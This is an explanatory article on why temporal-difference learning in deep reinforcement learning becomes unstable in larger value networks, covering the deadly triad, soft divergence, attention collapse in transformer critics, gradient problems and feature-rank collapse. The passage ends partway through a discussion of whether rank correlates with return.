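# Why temporal-difference learning becomes unstable in larger networks, and whether world-model losses stabilise it

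## What is temporal-difference learning, and why can it be unstable?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Rewards often come late. A good move in a video game, for example, may earn points only hundreds of frames later. TD learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, handles the delay by training the agent to predict its future reward and to correct each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the predictions. A well-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained to play Atari 2600 games.

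Networks that learn from fixed labels, such as image classifiers, generally improve as they grow. In several experiments with TD learning, however, larger networks scored only slightly better than smaller ones, or worse. Some researchers respond by also training the same network to predict its environment. Most of the proposed explanations for the problem start from how TD learning builds its own training targets.

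### The TD loss and a single update

A state s is the situation the agent faces. For an Atari agent, it is the last few frames on the screen. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A value network (also called a critic or Q-network) estimates the Q-value.

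True Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value now equals the expected reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. TD learning turns any mismatch between the two sides into a loss. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the usual squared form, here averaged over transitions:

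L(θ) = average of [ r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

Here θ is the network's weights, r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) is the target, and the difference inside the brackets is the TD error. Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the value network, and it computes the targets. Building targets from the model's own current or recent estimates is called bootstrapping. The training step treats the target as a constant and adjusts only the prediction Q(s, a), even though both come from nearly the same weights. This is called a semi-gradient update.

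Suppose a network estimates the value of moving left at 5. The agent moves left and receives a reward of 1, and the target network estimates the value of the best action in the next state at 6. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 5.94 = 6.94 and the TD error is 1.94. If the agent kept its values in a table and used a learning rate of 0.1, the entry would rise from 5 to 5.194 and every other entry would stay the same. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so the same update also shifts its predictions for similar states, and the next state usually looks very similar. If the next state's value rises by 0.1, the target for moving left will also rise once the target network is updated.

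Algorithms differ in how they choose a′, the next action inside the target. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, takes the action with the highest Q-value. This suits games with few possible actions, because the program has to compare them all. It also biases the target upward, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. An actor-critic method trains a second network, the actor, to choose actions, while the critic estimates their value. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes the same loss with a′ drawn from the policy. Actor-critic methods are the usual choice for simulated robots, because their joints move continuously and the program can't compare every possible action.

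### Moving targets

In supervised learning, a photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" however the network's weights change, so the loss is a fixed function that training can reduce. A TD target depends on the network's weights, so it changes as they do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the root cause of divergence is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a wider feedback loop, in which a change in the network alters how the agent acts, which alters the data it collects and therefore the next round of targets.

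An agent can avoid bootstrapping by playing to the end of an episode and using the discounted sum of the rewards it received, called the Monte Carlo return, as its label. For a fixed policy, these labels do not depend on the network. However, they are noisy, because each return is affected by the randomness of every later step, and delayed, because no label exists until the episode ends. An n-step return combines the two methods by adding up n discounted real rewards and then bootstrapping, so the network's own estimate has a weight of γⁿ instead of γ.

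Most deep TD agents keep bootstrapping but make the targets change more slowly. According to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), deep Q-learning introduced copying the current weights into a target network at intervals, while actor-critic methods move the target network a small way towards the current weights at each update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this helps because the target stays almost fixed between copies, so training becomes a series of ordinary regression problems. But solving each regression problem does not guarantee that the series ends in a good solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that target networks make the updates steadier without changing the solution they move towards.

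The other standard component is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the agent samples at random for training, so it can use each transition many times. The number of gradient updates per step of new experience is called the replay ratio, or update-to-data ratio. DQN makes one update for every four steps on Atari, a ratio of 0.25, whereas Fu and colleagues tested ratios from 1 to 8. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which the agent trains only on a fixed dataset. Reuse lets the agent learn more from limited experience, but older transitions come from policies it no longer follows. Learning about one policy from another policy's data is called off-policy learning.

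### A two-state example

TD learning can diverge with only two states and one weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents an example from the control theorists John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. Each state has one feature, 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, and the model estimates the state's value by multiplying the feature by a weight w. The estimates are therefore w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0, which the model can represent exactly by setting w to 0.

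Now update only the first state. Its target is 0 + γ · 2w, its current value is w, and the TD error is (2γ − 1)w. With a learning rate α, the new weight is

w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 1.08. If w starts at 1, the target is 1.8 and the error is 0.8, so the update raises w to 1.08. This also raises the second state's estimate from 2 to 2.16, and the next target to 1.944. The target has risen more than the prediction, so the error grows to 0.864. The weight grows 8% a step and reaches roughly 2,200 after a hundred steps. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it, and the weight grows with any discount factor above 0.5.

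Here w grows because the second state never gets its own correction. If that state is also updated, and it leads back to itself 95% of the time and otherwise ends the episode, its average target is 0.9 × 0.95 × 2w = 1.71w. This is below its prediction of 2w, so one update at the same learning rate shrinks w by 5.8%. An agent that trains on episodes as they unfold visits the second state 20 times, on average, for each visit to the first. Twenty of these corrections and one 8% rise from the first state leave w at about a third of its former size. If the training data instead contain both states equally often, each pair of updates still raises w by 1.7%, and w diverges.

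This example combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. Bootstrapping makes the target depend on w. Function approximation uses shared parameters instead of a table, which ties the second state's value to the first's. Off-policy data leave out the corrections that would have pulled both values back. Removing any one of the three stops the runaway growth. For instance, if a Monte Carlo return replaces the bootstrapped target, the target is always 0 and w shrinks by 10% a step.

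A target network does not prevent divergence in this example. While the copy is frozen at some weight, the first state's value moves towards 1.8 times that weight. The copy then takes on the new weight, and the process repeats. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that copying only slows the divergence. The economics survey cites a proof by Fellows and colleagues that sufficiently infrequent copying can make TD updates stable, even with off-policy data and a nonlinear model. This example must violate the proof's conditions, because a longer freeze only brings the growth per copy closer to 80%.

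The example is artificial, but the instability is not limited to it. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) showed that several methods guaranteed to converge on lookup tables can easily become unstable with function approximation, even when it is linear. It proposed gradient descent on the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which converges but may learn very slowly. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy) then examined when TD learning converges for linear models that predict the value of a fixed policy. If the training states come from the process as it runs, TD learning converges with probability 1, subject to technical conditions. For any other sampling distribution, there is some problem and some linear model on which it diverges. Even when TD learning converges, the paper's bound for one-step targets and γ = 0.9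 allows a final error up to ten times that of the best linear fit.

Even this guarantee does not hold for nonlinear models. The journal version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, contains a three-state problem in which changing a single parameter moves the value estimates along a spiral. TD updates keep moving the estimates outwards without limit, even though the data are on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the model somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way.

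These results show that TD learning can diverge at any size, but not that larger networks are worse. The two-state example gives some reason to expect the opposite. When van Hasselt and colleagues added one more learnable number u, so that each value became w × (feature + u), the estimates rose sharply at first and then returned to the correct value of 0. A table, which gives every state its own parameter, does not diverge. Theory for very wide networks is also fairly encouraging. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves that TD learning with a two-layer network converges in the limit of infinite width, provided that the tendency to settle on the best fit to a frozen target outweighs the target's movement. The proof covers an idealised continuous-time process with added noise and does not guarantee convergence at finite width.

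### Four meanings of "unstable"

Researchers use "unstable" for several different problems, and a network can have one without the others. In the two-state example the problem is diverging values, meaning that predictions grow beyond any possible return. Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for this in variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called estimates beyond that limit soft divergence. Estimates often rose past a million and then fell back below 100, but they did not grow without bound in any run.

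The pattern fits the deadly triad well. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs with one-step targets and 21% with ten-step targets. It also soft-diverged more often when sampling from the replay buffer was more heavily skewed. The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, but plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones. Double Q-learning soft-diverged in about 10% of runs at every network size.

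Falling return is a separate problem from divergence. Return is the reward the agent actually collects, and it can drop as training continues or be lower when a designer enlarges the network. Soft divergence was associated with poor scores overall, but the best-scoring settings used the larger networks, which produced the most impossible values under plain Q-learning. Some agents with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well. An agent that picks the highest-valued action needs the order of the values to be right, and the order can be right even when the values are wrong. The runs were short, at about 20 million frames, and the largest network had only 512 units in its hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about much bigger networks or longer training.

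Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets as training goes on. It matters especially in TD learning, where the targets keep changing. In the Atari game Seaquest, Kumar and colleagues found that the error in fitting targets rose during training while the score levelled off. They link this change to a fall in the rank of the network's features. The rising error suggests plasticity loss but doesn't prove it, because the targets themselves may have become harder to fit. Since plasticity loss is defined as a decline over training time, evidence for it does not yet show that larger networks lose more plasticity.

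Finally, "unstable" can mean variation between runs. Runs of the same program with different random seeds start from different weights, explore differently and may end with very different scores. The average score can look steady while some runs succeed and others fail, and three runs per setting are too few to tell how often that happens.

Atari studies usually report human-normalised scores, which rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1 (100%). These scores vary enormously between games. For example, van Hasselt and colleagues' best setting scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge and 5,719% on Atlantis. Researchers therefore often summarise the scores with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of scores across games and runs.

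## Do larger value networks perform worse?

Enlarging a value network while changing little else lowers the score, by anywhere from about a tenth to most of it, though a few designs improve with size. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists successful attempts at scaling, and in each one researchers also changed the architecture, the loss or the training procedure.

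The experiments enlarge networks by adding width (more units in each layer) or depth (more layers). Some agents learn offline, while others learn online, collecting new experience as they train. Some networks, unlike the plain ones, use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread.

### Transformer critics trained offline

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, improve steadily with size in supervised learning. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), named after its proposed method, Transformer Q-Learning, tested whether they also improve with size when used as critics. The agents learned offline to control a simulated robot arm in 25 tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In the cube-double tasks, for example, the arm has to pick up coloured cubes and put them in the right places.

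The critic treats each number describing the robot's state and action as a separate token, and computes the Q-value from an extra "value token". Dong and colleagues kept the critic at two layers and widened it from 0.4 million parameters to 1, 7 and 26 million. They trained each setting for a million updates on three random seeds, using the standard TD loss with a target network. In one comparison on the cube-double tasks, the average success rate fell from 46% with the smallest critic to 6% with the largest.

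Dong and colleagues traced the fall to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. In each layer, every token takes a weighted average over all the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1. Attention entropy measures how even these weights are. For token i it is

H_i = − Σ_j A_ij log A_ij

where A_ij is the weight of token j in token i's average. If 40 tokens all have the same weight, the entropy is log 40, or about 3.7. If two tokens share all the weight equally, it is about 0.7, and if one token has all of it, the entropy is 0.

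Attention entropy fell as the critics grew and came close to zero in the largest ones, so their Q-values depended mostly on a few of the numbers describing the state and action. A surface plot of the Q-values was smooth for the smallest critic but jagged for the largest, with sudden jumps and ripples. The actor learns to choose actions with high Q-values, so a false peak can draw it towards a bad action, and an offline agent cannot try the action and discover the mistake.

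TQL counters the collapse by controlling the entropy directly. For a single layer, the critic minimises

TD loss − αH

so higher entropy lowers the loss, and the positive number α sets by how much. Training also adjusts α, by minimising α(H − H̄), where H̄ is a target entropy. Suppose the target is 3.0 and the layer's entropy has dropped to 1.2. Then H − H̄ is −1.8, so raising α lowers this second loss. The larger α pushes the critic harder towards even weights. If the entropy rises above 3.0, the sign changes and α shrinks. Each layer has its own α, with a separate one for the value token. The target is below the maximum possible entropy, because the critic still has to learn which tokens matter.

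With this control, the average success rate over the 25 tasks rose by 43% in relative terms from the smallest critic to the largest, while that of earlier methods fell by a relative 10.6% on average. The largest TQL critic succeeded in 40% of attempts, so the smallest must have succeeded in about 28%.

Several other results support the diagnosis. Removing only the entropy term from the largest critic greatly reduced performance. A fixed bonus for high entropy, with no target, worked much less well than the adjustable one. The plain transformer's entropy fell least on the puzzle tasks, in which the arm solves a light-switching game, and these were also the tasks where extra size helped it slightly. Depth made little difference. With four layers instead of two, and the total still at about 26 million parameters, the plain transformer collapsed in the same way, and TQL scored 66% compared with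 67%.

The plain transformer already had layer normalisation, so layer normalisation alone did not prevent the collapse. Adding stabilising methods from supervised learning helped, but less consistently than entropy control. Those methods exist because attention can also collapse in supervised transformers, which suggests that TD learning is not the only cause. All the critics in these tests learned from bootstrapped targets, so the results do not show how much bootstrapping contributes.

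Tuning may also explain part of the contrast between the 43% gain and the 10.6% loss. Dong and colleagues tuned the learning rate of their largest critic separately, while two of the earlier methods, FQL and floq, kept their published settings at all four sizes. The earlier methods scored best at about 1 million parameters, the usual size for critics in this field, so their settings may simply suit that size.

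### Wider layers and mixtures of experts on Atari

Widening clearly harmed online agents on Atari, even though they can try the actions they overvalue and learn from the result, which might be expected to help them cope with size. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (Obando-Ceron, Sokar et al., 2024) tested DQN and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, including double Q-learning and n-step returns. Both agents process the screen with a convolutional encoder and pass the result through a layer of 512 units before the output layer. The study widened only this 512-unit layer, by up to eight times, and trained the agents on 20 games with five seeds per setting. Both agents scored worse as the layer grew, and Rainbow's IQM was around 40% lower at eight times the width.

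The researchers then divided a similar number of parameters among experts. A mixture of experts replaces a layer with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a learned rule that distributes the input among them. Each expert was a copy of the original layer, so eight experts had about as many parameters as one layer eight times as wide. The encoder outputs a grid with a list of features at each position, and each position served as a token, or one unit of input.

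In the most successful version, Soft MoE, every expert receives a blend of all the tokens. Let X be the matrix of tokens, one per row, and Φ a matrix of learned weights. The entries of XΦ are scores for how well each token matches each expert. A softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Applying it to XΦ across the tokens gives a matrix D, and the experts' inputs are the blends DᵀX. Soft MoE also applies a softmax across the experts to get a second matrix C, which it uses to mix the experts' outputs for each position.

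Going from one expert to eight raised Rainbow's score by 20%, and DQN also improved with more experts. A simpler version that sends each token to one expert helped Rainbow, but adding more experts brought no further gain.

The extra parameters contributed little to the improvement. When the researchers shrank the experts until their combined size roughly matched the original layer's, Rainbow scored about the same as with full-sized experts. Even a single expert with the soft weighting beat the original network. The choice of tokens also mattered, since treating the encoder's whole output as one token gave the worst scores of the three schemes they tried. The study therefore shows that a value network can have many more parameters without losing performance, but it doesn't show that the network needs them.

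The advantage of experts also depended on the length of training and the type of task. With only 100,000 interactions per game, experts made little difference to two agents built for small amounts of data, but they did help after 50 million steps. This could mean that damage to ordinary networks builds up during training, or that experts need more data to become useful. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, where the agents have no convolutional encoder, Soft MoE neither helped nor harmed performance. On Atari, the networks with experts had almost no neurons with near-zero activations, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues declined to claim that this caused the higher scores.

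### Depth and vanishing gradients

Adding layers can also stop a network from learning by weakening its gradients. A gradient indicates how a change in each layer would affect the loss. Backpropagation computes it from the last layer to the first, multiplying by a matrix of derivatives at each step:

gradient at layer ℓ = J(ℓ+1) × J(ℓ+2) × … × J(L) × gradient at layer L

Here L is the last layer, and J(k) describes how layer k responds to the layer before it. If each layer halves the gradient, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth and the early layers barely learn. If each layer doubles it, the gradient explodes. Each unit in a wider network also adds up more inputs, so the signals grow unless the designer scales the weights down.

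Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such problems explain why larger networks perform worse. They combined three depths with three widths to make nine networks of 2.4 to 80 million parameters, enlarging only the fully connected layers after the encoder. They first trained these networks to classify images. With fixed labels, both shallow and deep networks fitted the data. When the researchers reshuffled the labels at intervals, shallow networks partly recovered but deeper ones did not, and the gradients shrank with both depth and width.

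This experiment involves no bootstrapping, so changing targets alone can make a large network fail. But TD targets usually change much more gradually than they do in a random reshuffle, so the failure may be less severe in TD learning.

The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. On Atari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues mainly used PQN, an online form of Q-learning that relies on layer normalisation and has no target network or replay buffer. They trained it on ten games with three seeds per setting. Only shallow networks scored well, and in deeper ones returns and gradients collapsed. DQN and Rainbow also scored consistently worse as networks grew. Since PQN failed without a replay buffer or a target network, those two cannot be the whole cause.

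Two changes reversed the trend. The first, multi-skip connections, feeds the encoder's features directly into every later layer, which gives the gradient a short path back to the encoder. The second replaces the usual optimiser with Kron, which also uses an estimate of the loss's curvature. Either change alone kept PQN trainable at all nine sizes. In a separate test with a large network, increasing the number of later blocks connected to the encoder from one to five raised the mean human-normalised score from 0.25 to 0.58. An agent with both changes beat standard PQN in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%.

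A badly chosen learning rate could also make large networks fail, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried rates ten times higher and ten times lower than the default. Neither rate consistently helped, and weight decay, other activation functions and gradual changes to the learning rate didn't either. These results make poor tuning a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because the team tried only two alternative learning rates.

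The problem also affects agents that do not choose actions by comparing Q-values. PPO, for example, trains a policy directly and uses a value network only to assist that training. In two simulated control tasks, standard PPO collapsed as its networks grew, while a version with layer normalisation and the two changes remained stable at every depth and width.

Even SimBa, an architecture designed for large networks that combines layer normalisation with skip connections, performed worse as it grew under its default optimiser. The researchers varied its depth and width on four difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, using five seeds. When they switched to Kron and kept all other settings fixed, performance improved with size. Fu and colleagues, however, found that the value errors of similar regularised critics fell as width rose from 256 to 4,096 units. They did not vary depth, and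 they tried many batch sizes, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

### Harm, lack of gain and retuning

The table below compares the main tests, including a study of the actor-critic method A2C in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Learning | What grew | Layer normalisation | Effect of size | Retuned for size? |
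|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer critic (Dong and colleagues) | Offline | Mainly width | Yes | Severe harm on cube-double, slight gain on puzzles | Unclear |
| DQN and Rainbow (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | Online | Width of one layer | No | Harm | No, default settings |
| PQN (Creus Castanyer and colleagues) | Online | Depth and width | Yes | Severe harm, mostly from depth | Two other learning rates |
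| SimBa with its default optimiser (Creus Castanyer and colleagues) | Online | Depth and width | Yes | Harm | No |
| A2C (Zheng and colleagues) | Online | Width | Yes | Best size grows with compute | Yes |

Larger value networks can also perform worse in online learning and in architectures other than plain networks. The clearest cases of harm are the cube-double critics, the widened Rainbow and the deep PQN networks. The 10.6% average loss among earlier offline methods is much weaker evidence, because at success rates of around 30% it amounts to about three percentage points, which is closer to no gain than to a collapse. On some tasks, even the plain transformer improved up to 7 million parameters before getting worse at 26 million.

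Most of these tests don't show whether larger networks would do better with their own settings. Batch size, the number of transitions in each update, is one likely problem. At a replay ratio of 8, Fu and colleagues found that the best batch size increased with critic size, varying about fortyfold between small and large critics. With a batch 8 to 16 times too small, the agent needed about 52% more data to reach the same performance. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used a default batch size of 32 for DQN and Rainbow, so part of Rainbow's 40% loss could come from a batch too small for the wider layer. This is only a possibility, because Fu and colleagues studied regularised critics on simulated robots.

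Zheng and colleagues retuned much more thoroughly, in two games whose levels change between episodes, Starpilot and Craftax. At each of several compute budgets, they tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on four model sizes. They used the best combinations to derive formulas for setting both values at larger budgets. They then used the formulas to compare networks of different widths, with ten seeds per setting.

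The best model size, measured by computation per frame, grew roughly as total compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, so ten times the compute called for a model about 2.7 times larger. In Craftax, a final run with far more compute scored 54.0%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. Much of that gain may come from extra experience, since the run used 135 billion frames and the earlier agent used 4 billion.

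These results show that a larger reinforcement learning network can be worth training when its settings suit its size. They are weaker evidence about networks that learn Q-values, because A2C, unlike DQN, trains a policy directly and uses value estimates to judge whether actions turned out better than expected. Zheng and colleagues list value-based methods among those that still need testing.

Their study also contains an apparent case of a larger network doing worse. In Craftax, the larger of two models performed better than the smaller one at a budget of 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. But these comparisons fix the total compute, so the larger model trains on fewer frames. It might not have done worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ if both models had trained on the same number of frames.

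Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from the rules of the game. On most levels, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the next one, but the door out of the first level is always open. Agents first learn to fight, which is easier than reaching the door. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, they learn to head for the door and avoid fights. Because the new skill replaces the old one, the agent needs little extra capacity, and the smaller model benefits from having trained on more frames. They connect this to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Success rates for fighting and for entering the next level fit this explanation, though they describe it as a conjecture. If it is right, the reversal comes from how Craftax rewards different skills and is not evidence of unstable TD learning.

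## Why do a value network's features lose rank during training?

Extra size may help so little because TD training leaves much of a large network unused. Kumar and colleagues studied the features, the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer, and found that they varied in fewer and fewer independent ways as training went on. A large network therefore came to behave like a much smaller one. They called this implicit under-parameterisation because training produces it without any term in the TD loss that rewards it.

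### The feature matrix and its effective rank

A value network's backbone turns each input into a vector φ of d features, and the output layer computes the Q-value as a weighted sum of them, w · φ. The standard DQN for Atari has 512 features. Kumar and colleagues passed 2,048 transitions from the training data through the network and stacked the resulting feature vectors as the rows of a feature matrix Φ.

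If two rows are nearly identical, the output layer will usually give the two situations nearly the same value, which is called aliasing. Some aliasing is useful, since two screens that differ only in the background should have the same value. But too much aliasing prevents the network from distinguishing a safe position from a dangerous one.

The singular values of Φ, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, show how many directions the rows really use. Each one belongs to a direction in the space of features, and it is large if the rows extend far along that direction. The effective rank, or srank, is the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum:

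srank(Φ) = smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

Suppose a network with six features has singular values of 50, 30, 15, 4, 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 100. The first three sum to 95 and the first four to 99, so srank is 4. After more training, the values are 95, 4.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.03. They still sum to 100, but the first two now sum to 99.5, so srank is 2. The ordinary rank, which counts every singular value above zero, is 6 in both cases. The weak directions still hold information, but the output layer needs large weights to use it, and gradient descent learns those weights slowly.

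### Evidence that bootstrapping causes the loss

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN offline on five Atari games, using 2.5 million transitions recorded from an online agent. After an early learning period, srank fell in every game, often to between 20 and 100 out of 512. It generally began to fall near the point where the agent's return peaked, and the return then tended to drop too. The same pattern appeared in simulated robot tasks and in a 16 × 16 gridworld maze small enough to compute the true values exactly.

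To find the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time. For example, they replaced DQN with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that guards against overvaluing actions that aren't in the data.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Did rank still collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much data | Too little data | Yes |
| New random weights before each round of fitting | Poor or damaged weights | Yes |
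| CQL instead of DQN | Overvalued actions outside the data | Yes |
| Evaluating one fixed policy | A changing policy | Yes |
| Monte Carlo returns as targets | Bootstrapping | No |
| Exact values of the current policy as targets | Bootstrapping, while the policy still changes | No |

Rank collapsed only when the targets came from the network's own estimates. Preserving rank did not require the noise in Monte Carlo returns, because the exact values in the last row contain no noise and preserved it too. In the test with new random weights, the network started undamaged, so the problem must have reached it through the targets, which came from the previous network.

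In the gridworld, the researchers could also check how well the features represented the optimal Q-values, by fitting those values as a weighted sum of the features. The fitting error rose as rank collapsed. In an easier version, where every cell had its own input, srank ended only about five below that of a network trained on the true values. The fitting error fell during training in this version, and the agent performed well.

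Online agents lost rank too. In DQN and Rainbow, srank fell earlier and further at higher replay ratios (more updates per step of experience), and returns were lower. When Kumar and colleagues compared DQN agents after equal numbers of updates, those with higher replay ratios still had lower rank in four of the five games, so the total number of updates doesn't fully explain the difference.

Rank does not always fall in online learning, though. Kumar and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for simulated robots. At high replay ratios, its rank rose on three simpler tasks, where it performed well, and fell on Ant, a harder task with a four-legged robot, where it did worse. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the srank of a standard DQN rose from about 107 to about 119, out of a possible 128, over 40 million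 steps of training on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout.

### Repeated backups in a kernel model

Kumar and colleagues offer two mathematical arguments for why bootstrapping should reduce rank. The simpler one replaces the network with a kernel machine, a model that spreads each correction to other inputs according to a fixed measure of similarity. Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the model computes targets from its previous estimates and then fits them, with a penalty that favours smooth solutions. The fit does not reproduce the targets exactly but multiplies them by a matrix A, which shrinks some directions more than others:

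Q_(k+1) = A (R + γ P Q_k)

Here R lists the rewards and P describes how one state–action pair leads to the next under a fixed policy. If every estimate starts at 0, repeating this step k times gives a geometric sum:

Q_k = A (I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1)) R, where S = γPA

Along a direction in which S has eigenvalue λ, the sum in brackets gives a weight of (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ). For two directions with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are both 1 after one round, 1.9 and 1.5 after two, and about 6.5 and 2.0 after ten. They eventually approach 10 and 2. The direction with the larger eigenvalue makes up a growing share of the total, so srank tends to fall.

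The proof assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy and a normal matrix S, so the absolute values of S's eigenvalues equal its singular values. If the eigenvalues are also real and nonnegative, srank never rises from one round to the next. Otherwise it may rise, and the theorem guarantees only an infinite subsequence of rounds along which it does not.

This argument does not fully explain the loss of rank. The weights level off at a ratio of 5 to 1, so the model predicts a limited decline, not a collapse that continues throughout training. It also describes the rank of the matrix that turns rewards into values, whereas the experiments measured the network's features. The same geometric sum appears even when a table learns the values perfectly. In that case A changes nothing, S is γP, and the sum converges to the correct answer. True values, which depend most on the slowly changing parts of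 the environment, are therefore somewhat concentrated in a few directions.

### Compounding losses in deep linear networks

The other argument lets the features change. It uses a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions between them, so its output is just a product of matrices. For a network with N layers, gradient descent changes each singular value of the feature layers at a speed proportional to

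p × σ^(2 − 2/(N − 1))

where p measures how strongly the loss pulls in that direction. With five layers the exponent is 1.5. If one singular value is four times as large as another and the pull is equal, it grows eight times as fast, and the gap widens. With three layers the exponent is 1, so under an equal pull both grow in proportion and only a difference in pull can separate them. The formula thus implies that depth strengthens the effect, although Kumar and colleagues did not test this. On Seaquest, they did find that the largest singular values of a real DQN grew far faster than the rest.

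This happens within a single round of fitting, and it can happen in supervised learning too. With bootstrapping, the loss of rank can also build up from one round to the next. Suppose the new targets almost equal the network's previous estimates, as they do when learning has nearly finished. The network could keep its old weights, with almost no error and no change in rank. But if training also favours low rank, the network ends up with a slightly worse fit and a lower rank. The next targets then come from this lower-rank network, and the process repeats.

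Kumar and colleagues write the preference as an explicit penalty, λ × srank, added to the fitting error. The network then accepts an error e only if its rank falls by at least e/λ. With λ = 0.5, for example, an error of 1 is worth accepting only for a drop of 2 or more. Adding up the rounds gives

srank after k rounds ≤ srank at the start + Σ c_j − Σ e_j/λ_j

where c_j is the most that rewards and transitions can add to the rank in round j. Close to the correct values c_j is zero, so rank falls in any round that leaves some error. This would mean that a network can lose rank just as it approaches the right answer.

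The argument assumes very small gradient steps, at least three linear layers with matching singular values in all but the last, and a network that can represent every target exactly. A bigger assumption is the srank penalty, which stands in for gradient descent's preference for low-rank features. Kumar and colleagues say that the true form of this preference is unknown and that they chose srank to simplify the analysis. The formula for the singular values gives some reason to expect such a preference, but the second half of the argument assumes it exists and shows how rank losses would then compound.

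### A penalty on the singular values

If low rank harms the agent, raising it should help. Srank changes in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. Kumar and colleagues instead added a small multiple of this penalty to the TD loss:

L_p(Φ) = σ_max² − σ_min²

The penalty pushes the largest singular value down and the smallest up. In the six-feature example, it is about 2,500 for the network with srank 4 and about 9,025 for the one with srank 2.

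| Agent | Learning | Games improved | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Offline | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
| CQL | Offline | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | Online, 4 updates per step | 12 of 16 | +20.6% |
| DQN | Online | Not reported | −11.5% |

The offline results for DQN are the most consistent, but DQN performs poorly on small fixed datasets, so it had a lot of room to improve. CQL, which was designed for such data, gained much less. In a separate test with four times as much data, the penalty failed to raise offline DQN's rank in Pong and the agent performed poorly, which is consistent with the idea that rank affects performance.

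However, part of the penalty's benefit could come from smaller features rather than higher rank, because halving every feature would cut the penalty to a quarter and leave srank unchanged. Kumar and colleagues say the penalty treats a symptom, not the root cause, and suggest auxiliary losses as an alternative.

### Rank and return in a broader test

The penalty results don't show whether low rank causes low returns or merely accompanies them. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues examined the link in many more settings in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022). When they tested one offline algorithm with a batch size of 32 and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank scored better on Atari, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. When they added more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with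 collapsed rank did as well as the best agents in the first test, and some with high rank did badly.

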